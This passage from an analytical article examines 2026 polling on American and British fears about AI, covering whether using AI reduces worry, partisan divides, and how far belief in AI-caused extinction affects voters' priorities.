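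Much of the fear is about people using AI to do harm. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own. Respondents had to choose between the two, so the figures don't show how many worry about both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans do worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

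Many respondents also know little about the executives. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, polled about 1,800 people in January and found that 44 per cent had no opinion of Sam Altman, compared with 18 per cent for Mark Zuckerberg. Slingshot Strategies found that most people didn't know enough about the AI companies to tell them apart. Quinnipiac's 74 per cent may reflect a general dislike of technology companies more than a judgement about whether Altman or Amodei believes his own warnings.

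Some of the public's fear of AI doesn't depend on the companies. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, brought up the film *Terminator* and said people relate to it, but his main worry was self-driving trucks.

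People do seem to be impressed when they hear that a company has acted against its own interests. When Slingshot Strategies described Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, respondents from both political parties praised the company, and some counted the government's ban in its favour. Without that description, though, anyone who had never heard of the dispute could not have given Anthropic credit for it.

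### Does using AI make people less afraid?

In a British survey for the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, over half of those who did not use AI saw it as a risk, compared with a quarter of regular users. People who dislike AI are more likely to avoid it, so this difference does not prove that using AI reassures people.

This alone could produce the whole difference. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people see AI as a risk, and that using it never changes anyone's mind. If 30 per cent of the worried people and 60 per cent of the others use AI regularly, 12 regular users are worried and 36 are not, so a quarter of them are worried. Of the other 52 people, 28 are worried, or 54 per cent. These invented figures match the British result even though using AI reassured nobody.

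The best American data come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July. The centre asked whether AI's impact over the next ten years would be positive or negative, for the country and for particular parts of life. Heavy users in the table are people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month.

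| Share expecting a negative impact on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States as a whole | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were much more hopeful about education, where they may have felt the benefits themselves, but on jobs and privacy they were as pessimistic as people who had never used AI. Any reassurance that comes from using AI therefore seems limited to some subjects. The centre did not ask about extinction.

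The relation also reverses when age groups are compared. Among people aged 65 and over, 34 per cent had not used AI in the past month and 30 per cent expected it to harm the country. Among those under 30, 15 per cent had not used it, but 47 per cent expected harm. Young people may have more to lose from changes in the job market. CBS News found that younger Americans were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses, and suggested familiarity with AI as the reason. In the Annenberg survey, however, younger people were considerably more pessimistic about jobs than older people.

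Most of the Annenberg respondents had answered the same questions in February and March, and the two rounds show how selection might work. In the first round, 46 per cent of non-users and 34 per cent of heavy users expected AI to harm the country, a gap of 12 points. By the summer the gap had grown to 25 points, though the figure for the whole sample fell only from 42 to 39 per cent. The share of people who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 per cent. If some people who disliked AI stopped using it, the gap would widen without anyone changing their opinion. Chance may also have contributed, since the second round included only 253 non-users.

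Over a longer period, Americans have become more pessimistic about AI even as more of them use it. TechSpot reports that the share who told Quinnipiac they never used AI tools fell from 33 per cent in April 2025 to 27 per cent in its March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent in the same poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. The figure was 53 per cent in September, so that month's alarm doesn't seem to have made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on their daily lives.

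Other pollsters found a similar trend. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement. In a June survey of 3,488 adults, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 50 per cent a year earlier. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) notes that the share among people under 30 rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 55 per cent in 2026.

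These trends don't show that using AI frightens people, or even that it fails to reassure them. If starting to use AI cut a person's chance of being worried from 54 to 25 per cent, the six-point fall in the share of non-users would have lowered national worry by less than two points, and news about layoffs, deepfakes or data centres could easily have outweighed that. To separate the effect of use from the reasons people choose it, researchers would have to give AI tools to randomly chosen non-users and later compare their answers with those of non-users who did not get the tools.

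Even if such an experiment found that using AI reassures people, their new confidence might not come from knowledge. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a July survey in which 5,154 adults judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49 per cent right and the whole sample 48 per cent, about the same as random guessing. But 82 per cent of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59 per cent of the whole sample. The respondents came from an online panel of volunteers, so the exact percentages may be off, but that is unlikely to explain why daily users felt so much better informed yet scored almost the same.

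### Executives' warnings against a real incident

Engagious, a message-testing firm, tested arguments for regulating AI on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026 (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to show how they react to each passage.

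The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and the firm reports a sizable persuasive effect.

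Engagious also changed other parts of the script, which weakens the comparison. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe was true of them, and argued instead that AI is dehumanizing. The new script also admitted that the danger sounds like a Hollywood movie. Any of these changes may have made listeners more receptive. Engagious doesn't report the groups' sizes or scores, or say who paid for the work. The client presumably wanted safety rules, since Engagious was looking for the story that best builds support for them and calls the optimistic script the opposition's.

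It makes sense that listeners gave more weight to a documented attack than to the word of executives with something to sell, but they may have given it too much. The attack was only a break-in, though Engagious describes it as science fiction becoming reality.

The conservatives' resistance in the first round fits a longer trend. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups had three years of warnings from the same companies. Conservatives may not have believed the companies, or they may have followed President Trump, who opposes a slowdown. In Politico's poll, however, 17 per cent of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly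 destroy humanity.

### How deep the belief goes

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, although people who really expected extinction might be expected to treat it as politically urgent.

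By subtraction, only about 2 of the 27 per cent of voters who called extinction likely put AI in their top two, or roughly one in fourteen. Among everyone else it was about 4 of 73, or one in eighteen. The small difference suggests that, for many of the voters who called extinction likely, the belief does not affect what they do.

Saying that voters "don't care" is too harsh. A voter who can choose only two issues may pick rent and healthcare because she has to pay for them this month, or because she thinks politicians can do something about them. Theusch told the Associated Press that he could not control where AI would go. Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their lives, and that opinion can then change quickly.

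The wording of the questions also explains much of the gap between 27 per cent and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent. A person can be somewhat concerned about a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying without thinking it likely. Politico's figure falls between the two partly because it includes people who saw only a moderate risk. Only 48 per cent in that poll wanted to pause AI development, so at least 15 per cent saw a moderate or greater risk of humanity's destruction but did not call for a pause.

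People have reacted much more strongly to data centres, which they can see. Between the two rounds of the Annenberg survey, the share who opposed new ones in their area rose from 49 to 61 per cent.
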